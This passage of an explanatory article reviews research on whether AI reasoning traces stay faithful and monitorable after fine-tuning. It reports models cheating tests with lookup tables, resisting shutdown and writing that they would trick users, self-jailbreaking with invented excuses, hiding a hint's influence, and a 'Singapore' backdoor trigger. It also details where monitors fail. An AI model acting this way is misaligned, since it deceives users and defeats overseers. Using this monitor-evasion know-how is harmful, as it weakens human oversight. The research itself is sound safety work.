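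In the second task, 4B and 12B Gemma models had to repair faulty programs and earned a reward for passing visible tests. They learned to cheat by storing the expected outputs in a lookup table. The 4B models passed nearly all the visible tests but only about 32% of the hidden ones. After ordinary training or training with the gradient mask, the trace almost never showed the lookup table. After training with the other three methods, the trace showed it much more often, though the models still cheated.

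The third task tested whether the effect carries over to hints absent from training. Jia and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on ordinary maths problems and added wrong hints only afterward. The model trained with CoT Gradient was as accurate as the one given ordinary training and followed wrong hints about as often. When it followed one, its trace mentioned the hint around 90% of the time, while ordinary training made such mentions less common.

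Copying could account for some of this improvement. In the programming task, a trace counts as disclosing the cheat if lookup code appears anywhere inside the think block. In the printed example, the trace contains the lookup-table program and the answer repeats it. Such a trace shows what the model is about to do but not why, and copying the answer from it also makes the trace look sufficient. Jia and colleagues don't report how often traces repeat the answer. The maths problems provide stronger evidence, because explicit acknowledgment of hints held steady under CoT Gradient but declined under ordinary training.

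### Reading the results together

A model that improves on one test doesn't always improve on another. In *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained three models to do better on one test at a time. Among four tests that alter the reasoning trace, training for one improved another in 45 of 72 comparisons on science questions and 51 of 72 on logic questions. Gains carried over more reliably from training for a test that makes the model unlearn the knowledge behind a reasoning step and checks whether the answer changes.

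Li and Debnath interpret corruption results alongside the echo rate and the valid reasoning rate. Adding suppression separates a trace the model needs from one that can only sway it:

| Does the trace only repeat the answer? | Accuracy without the trace | Answer after a corrupted step | What the results support | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | Falls sharply | Often follows the error | The answer depends on the steps | Qwen with mask and anchor, maths |
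| No | Falls sharply | Seldom follows the error | The model uses the trace but can recover from a bad step | Qwen with teacher traces, maths |
| No | Falls sharply, but recovers with filler | Seldom follows the error | Extra computation helps, whatever the trace contains | None in these experiments |
| No | Hardly changes | Sometimes follows the error | The trace can sway the answer, but the model doesn't need it | Qwen and Gemma with teacher traces, bank messages |
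| No | Hardly changes | Almost never follows the error | No sign that the answer uses the trace | Untuned Gemma, bank messages |
| No | Falls a little | Almost never follows the error | Unclear, because forcing a direct answer may itself do harm | Untuned Qwen, bank messages |
| Yes | Hardly changes | Often follows the error | The model copies text, and the trace contains no reasoning | Qwen with mask alone, bank messages |

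## What a present or missing trace tells an overseer

Someone who oversees a model in daily use usually has only the prompt, the trace, any actions the model took and its final answer. They can rarely rerun the model with its reasoning corrupted or suppressed. People can't read all of these records, so companies such as OpenAI use a second model, called a monitor, to search them for signs of cheating, deception or outside influence. Fine-tuning can leave the monitor with no trace to read, or change what a complete trace reveals.

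### What an empty block is evidence of

An empty think block may look as if the model is hiding something. After answer-only training, though, the model may simply have learned the format. Whether an empty block is evidence of misbehavior depends on how often it appears with and without misbehavior. If $M$ means that the model misbehaved and $E$ that its block is empty, then

$$\frac{P(M \mid E)}{P(\text{not } M \mid E)} = \frac{P(M)}{P(\text{not } M)} \times \frac{P(E \mid M)}{P(E \mid \text{not } M)}$$

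Qwen3-8B left every block empty on chemistry questions after training on empty blocks. For a model like that, the last fraction is 1, so an empty block on a chemistry question is no evidence about whether the model misbehaved. If a hypothetical model instead left its block empty on 1% of ordinary requests and on 20% of those where it cheats, the fraction would be 20, and an empty block would be a good reason to look closer. An overseer therefore needs to know how often the model skips its trace on ordinary questions of the same kind.

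An empty reasoning block gives an auditor less to examine, even when its cause is innocent. *Why2Speak* (2026) studied models that decide whether to intervene or stay silent. Fine-tuning on examples without reasoning traces improved decisions made with thinking off, but it suppressed the reasoning that auditors would read. Including the model's own traces in the examples, while still training only on the decision, preserved reasoning in about 99% of cases. The model didn't improve on hard cases, perhaps because this training used only traces that had already led to the right decision.

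### What a monitor loses without the trace

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) measured how much a monitor gains from reading the trace. Monitorability here means how well a monitor can predict a property of a model's behavior, such as whether it used a hint. The 13 evaluations are of three types. The first type changes the prompt and tests whether the monitor can tell that the change affected the answer. The second tests whether the monitor can identify which solution method the model used. The third tests whether the monitor can predict a property of the output that the researchers can check, such as whether the model cheated on a programming task.

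The score, called g-mean², multiplies the share of positive cases that the monitor catches by the share of negative cases that it correctly clears:

$$\text{g-mean}^2 = \text{true positive rate} \times \text{true negative rate}$$

A monitor that flags everything scores zero, and so does one that flags nothing. Flagging at random scores at most 0.25.

In almost every setting, monitors did far better with the trace than with only the actions and final output. Longer reasoning also made models easier to monitor. A smaller model that reasons for longer can be about as capable as a larger one that reasons briefly, and easier to monitor, but it uses more computing power. OpenAI calls this extra computation a monitorability tax. Asking the model follow-up questions also helped, mostly because of its new reasoning traces, which were more revealing than its answers.

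Missing traces can lower the monitor's score sharply. Suppose a monitor catches 90% of cheating and wrongly flags 5% of honest responses when it has a trace, and flags nothing when the reasoning block is empty. With every trace present, its score is 0.9 × 0.95, or about 0.86. If fine-tuning empties half the blocks at random, the monitor catches 45% of cheating and wrongly flags 2.5% of honest responses, so its score falls to about 0.44.

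Something similar happened in a leading model, though not through answer-only fine-tuning. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra's traces were less useful to monitors than its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol's. Most of the difference came from shorter traces, including more that were empty or nearly empty. On three sets of tasks, the gap largely closed when OpenAI compared the two models' longer traces at equal lengths.

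It remained on two others. In one, a patient's stated opinion shifted Astra's answers to health questions, but Astra's traces gave what looked like an independent medical argument. Astra's final answers mentioned the opinion more often than Sol's did, so a monitor that read only the outputs did better with Astra than with Sol on this test. On average across the tests, though, a monitor that saw everything generally did worse with Astra.

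### Harmful behavior learned with thinking off

Fine-tuning a model on harmful behavior in one narrow area can make it behave badly in many others, an effect called emergent misalignment. In 2025 researchers tested whether this also happens when training contains no reasoning but the model reasons afterward. They turned off thinking in Qwen3-32B and fine-tuned it on subtly harmful advice, using separate datasets for medicine, law and security. Then they turned thinking back on and tested the model outside its training area.

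The fine-tuned model resisted shutdown 10% of the time, up from 0% before training. Its false answers on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, rose by 45%. A control model trained on correct medical advice misbehaved much less, so the content of the answers mattered, not just the training format. One of DeepSeek's distilled models also became broadly misaligned.

A GPT-4.1 monitor then looked for warning signs in the reasoning behind the bad responses. How well it did depended on what the model had written:

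- **Resisting shutdown.** The model often wrote openly that it would trick the user, and the monitor flagged 76% of these cases.
- **A command that deletes a computer's files.** The monitor flagged only 13% of the cases where the model called the command safe, mainly because the reasoning and the answer plainly disagreed.
- **Taking several sleeping pills at once.** In 87% of cases the reasoning was false but sounded innocent, for example describing a dangerous dose as normal, and the monitor did poorly.

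The researchers had told the monitor not to flag errors that require outside knowledge to spot, because a real monitoring system can't check every fact. A monitor with medical knowledge might have caught more of the false claims about pills. These rates also cover only bad responses, so they don't show how often the monitor would raise false alarms.

A clean trace is more reassuring when the monitor catches a larger share of harmful responses. Suppose one response in ten is harmful and the monitor never flags a harmless one. If it catches 76% of harmful responses, an unflagged response still has a 2.6% chance of being harmful. If it catches only 13%, the chance is 8.8%, barely below the original 10%.

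The model could apparently still give the correct medical facts. When the researchers replaced the usual chat markers with a prompt describing an honest speaker, its answers about sleeping pills were as accurate as before training. The false reasoning was therefore tied to the assistant role in which the model had been trained to give bad advice.

In another experiment, the model learned to misbehave only when the prompt contained "Country: Singapore". No training example discussed this trigger, yet it often appeared in the model's trace as a reason for its decision. When the prompt also contained the year 2026, which could have been a trigger but was irrelevant, the trace mostly discussed Singapore.

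Training on answers changed what the model later wrote in its traces, which sometimes exposed the new behavior and sometimes disguised it. No training example contained a trace, so the model was not directly taught to hide its reasoning. It may have learned to write misleading advice and then written its reasoning the same way.

Other models may be less prone to this. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found consistent emergent misalignment in only 2 of 12 open models, both with more than 200 billion parameters. In most cases, stopping training early avoided it while keeping over 90% of the performance on the trained task. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) warn that most studies use a small set of questions, and that measured rates depend on the choice of judge and thresholds.

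### Harmless training that weakens refusals

A model can also become less safe after training on ordinary maths and programming problems. Yong and Bach (2026), in *Self-Jailbreaking*, gave 313 harmful requests to nine reasoning models and to the original models from which they were trained. The original models gave harmful answers to fewer than 5% of the requests, and the reasoning models to between 60% and 95%. Some of the reasoning models were trained on reasoning traces, some by reinforcement learning, and one with both.

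Many of the traces show how the model recognized a problem with a request and then justified helping anyway. Asked to plan the theft of customers' card details, one model noted that this was a serious crime, then suggested that the user might be a security professional testing defenses, although the user hadn't said so. Yong and Bach call this self-jailbreaking, because the model supplies the kind of excuse that a user would normally invent to get around its refusals. Self-jailbreaking appeared in roughly 20–60% of the harmful responses, depending on the model. In more than 85% of those cases, the model had also written that the request was harmful or illegal.

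These excuses affected the model's internal state. Yong and Bach stopped one model after it wrote an excuse and had it rewrite the sentence until the excuse was gone. The original sentences moved the internal state toward compliance by 3.1 on Yong and Bach's scale and lowered the perceived harm by 2.9. The rewritten sentences had almost no effect on either. This is better evidence that the reasoning mattered than the text alone.

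Adding 50 examples of safety reasoning to the 1,000 training examples raised the refusal rate above 95% without hurting performance on maths and science. But about 37% of the resulting model's safe responses still contained an excuse of this kind in the trace. Flagging every such sentence would raise many false alarms, so a monitor has to check what the model did next.

*When Thinking Backfires* (2025) found that training on logic and common-sense reasoning also tended to make models less safe, though a small OLMo model improved slightly on one test. Yong and Bach also cite earlier work in which preventing reasoning models from thinking made them much safer. They say this is because the models had no chance to make excuses. A missing trace can therefore make a model harder to oversee but less likely to comply with a harmful request.

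### Hints at four stages of training

Developers usually train a model in several stages, and each stage can change what the model's traces reveal. Dhoot compared four public checkpoints of OLMo-3: after pretraining, after supervised fine-tuning, after preference training (which teaches a model to favor one response over another), and after reinforcement learning with checkable rewards. Dhoot chose 100 multiple-choice questions that the pretrained model could usually answer, added a wrong answer to each prompt as a hint, formatted as part of the question's metadata, and sampled 20 responses per question from each checkpoint. A judge model checked whether OLMo-3 followed the hint and whether the trace concealed the hint's influence.

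| Checkpoint | Followed the wrong hint | Concealment when it did | Common pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | About 10% | Highest of the four | Endless repetition, or reasoning placed after the answer |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Nearly twice as often | 43% | Worked out the right answer, noted the conflict and gave in |
| Preference training | Slightly less often | Over 50% | Changed a number or an assumption to reach the hinted answer |
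| Reinforcement learning | Least often | Similar to preference training | Cited other parts of the metadata |

The pretrained model's high concealment rate is misleading because the scoring treated failures to reason in the expected format as hidden influence from the hint. Of the responses counted as concealment, 6% had an empty trace, another 9% gave the answer before any reasoning, and most of the rest repeated the question at great length without discussing the hint. An overseer could easily make the same mistake with a fine-tuned model that has learned to leave its think block empty.

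Preference training seems to have changed the traces in a more worrying way. After supervised fine-tuning, the model often wrote that the metadata disagreed with its own calculation. After preference training, it would silently drop a minus sign or redefine a term so that the calculation led to the hinted answer. A monitor would find a complete, relevant argument and might miss the hint. Letting the model reason first reduced unfaithful behavior at the other three stages, but not after preference training.

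The concealment rate covers only responses that followed the hint, so it can fall while the number of responses that conceal the hint's use stays about the same. If the model followed the hint a little under 20% of the time after supervised fine-tuning, it followed the hint without saying so in about 8% of all responses, which may be no lower than before. The results come from one family of models. A smaller test on harder science questions showed a similar but noisier pattern.

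### When later training makes traces easier or harder to monitor

Companies often train models to reason more briefly because long traces cost more. In *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026) trained three models this way with three kinds of reinforcement learning. Monitors could still tell when a user's views had influenced an answer from traces up to 70% shorter. But under the tightest length target, misleading cues in medical questions became harder to detect, and the g-mean² score for Qwen3-4B fell from 0.87 to 0.62.

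The researchers also tested whether a trace helps another model predict answers to similar questions. After training, traces became significantly less helpful in 11 of 15 settings, mostly because the models answered less consistently. One Olmo model still described blood glucose as the main sign of diabetes, but its answers followed glucose levels less reliably. An overseer who used the trace to predict the model's next diagnosis would often be wrong.

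Reinforcement learning without a length penalty can make models easier to monitor, depending on the training data. Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026), in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, found that most gains in monitorability came in the first 300 steps and that training on instruction-following helped most. Models that became more accurate didn't always become easier to monitor. The gains in monitorability coincided with more attention to the prompt, and often with less attention from the answer to the reasoning trace. A better monitorability score is therefore weak evidence that the answer depends more on the trace.

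Developers can also train for monitorability directly. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, reward traces that carry information about what follows. For each prompt, the model writes $n$ traces $z_1, \dots, z_n$, each followed by an output $o_i$. The reward for each pair is

$$r_i = \frac{1}{\ell_i}\,\log\frac{p_{ii}}{(p_{i1} + \dots + p_{in})/n}$$

where $p_{ik}$ is the probability the model gives output $o_i$ after the prompt and trace $z_k$, and $\ell_i$ is the length of that output. The reward is high when an output is much more likely after its own trace than after the other traces for the same prompt. A second term discourages the model from changing which outputs follow a given trace, so that it can't easily invent a private code.

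Anwar and colleagues first shortened the traces of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, then used their method to recover 56% of the lost monitorability on science questions while keeping 80% of the reduction in length. They also applied the method to a small model that had learned to hide its cheating on programming tasks. The share of cheating that a monitor caught rose from 1.4% to 37.4%, while false alarms rose only from 2.9% to 3.9%.

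This method is unlikely to restore reasoning in a model that has stopped doing it entirely. If every trace for a prompt is empty, the fraction inside the logarithm is 1 and every reward is zero, so training has nothing to reinforce. An echo trace could earn a high reward because it predicts the answer well. Echoes probably don't explain the gains on science questions, where a judge rated whether each trace contained all the reasoning needed to reach the answer.

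Other training can weaken the evidence that traces provide. Nishimura-Gasparian, working with the evaluation group METR, found that a small amount of fine-tuning can increase a model's control over its visible reasoning. That control remained low, however, and the study didn't show that monitoring became less effective.

### How far to trust a trace

Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI argue in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* that a trace can be useful without being a full account of the model's computation. For example, if a model does a long multiplication without writing that 2 × 2 = 4, a monitor that can fill in that step can still follow the calculation. The researchers consider complete faithfulness too strict a requirement and perhaps impossible to measure.

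*Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) reports cases in which the monitor failed even though the model needed its trace to reach the answer. Many researchers expect traces to be most reliable on hard tasks, where a model has to write out its steps to succeed, but a trace can contain the steps of a calculation without mentioning what led the model to choose it.

A monitor can also fail when it has all the information it needs. In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) had three OpenAI models judge security analyses written by DeepSeek's 14B student. The judges saw the program, the trace, the answer and a reference answer. They chose the correct grade out of three 42% of the time. Always choosing the most common grade would have been correct 53% of the time. Human experts given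 the same material agreed with each other moderately well. More faithful traces wouldn't have fixed this problem.

In the second experiment, a monitor correctly judged in all 22 cases whether a false appeal to authority had changed the answer. But a simple rule based only on the final answer did equally well, so the result doesn't show whether the trace was useful.

Traces are more useful for finding problems than for ruling them out. If a model writes that it will deceive the user and then does so, an overseer can act on that without knowing whether the trace describes the whole computation. A trace with nothing suspicious in it is much weaker evidence that there is no problem, especially after fine-tuning, unless the developer has measured how often the monitor misses that kind of problem in that model.

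### What to report after fine-tuning

Twist and colleagues recommend testing whether a fine-tuned model still produces reasoning traces as well as whether it answers correctly. Guan and colleagues say that OpenAI will report monitorability for its future frontier reasoning models for as long as it relies on monitoring traces. Fine-tuning can change a model's behavior enough that scores for the original no longer apply, so whoever fine-tunes it needs to run the tests again. The evidence so far suggests reporting the following:

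| What to report | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Valid, empty, missing and truncated reasoning rates before and after, for each kind of task | Traces can disappear on one subject and survive on another |
| The chat template, the loss mask, and whether thinking was on in training and in testing | An overseer can then tell a trained format from unusual behavior |
| The echo rate, and what happens to accuracy when the trace is suppressed | A complete trace may contain no reasoning, or none that the model needs |
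| The monitor's catch and false-alarm rates with the trace, with only actions and outputs, and with both | The comparison shows what the trace adds |
| Safety tests with thinking on and with it off | The two modes can behave differently after the same training |
| Results from several points during training | Reasoning can disappear, and misalignment can appear, partway through a run |

Some monitorability scores will be impossible to report. If a hint no longer changes the model's answers, a monitor has no influence to detect, and random variation can look like a drop in monitorability. OpenAI withholds the score for this type of test when fewer than 10% of the questions show a detectable effect.

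Li, Ma and colleagues propose that developers attach a short statement to each claim about oversight. The statement would name the property claimed and the material examined, such as the raw trace or only a summary of it. It would also mark each step from the model's computation to the monitor's verdict as supported, unsupported or assumed. For the Qwen model that wrote echo traces on bank messages, developers could claim visible reasoning but not that the reasoning led to the label. The bank therefore shouldn't present the traces to customers as the reason for a decision.
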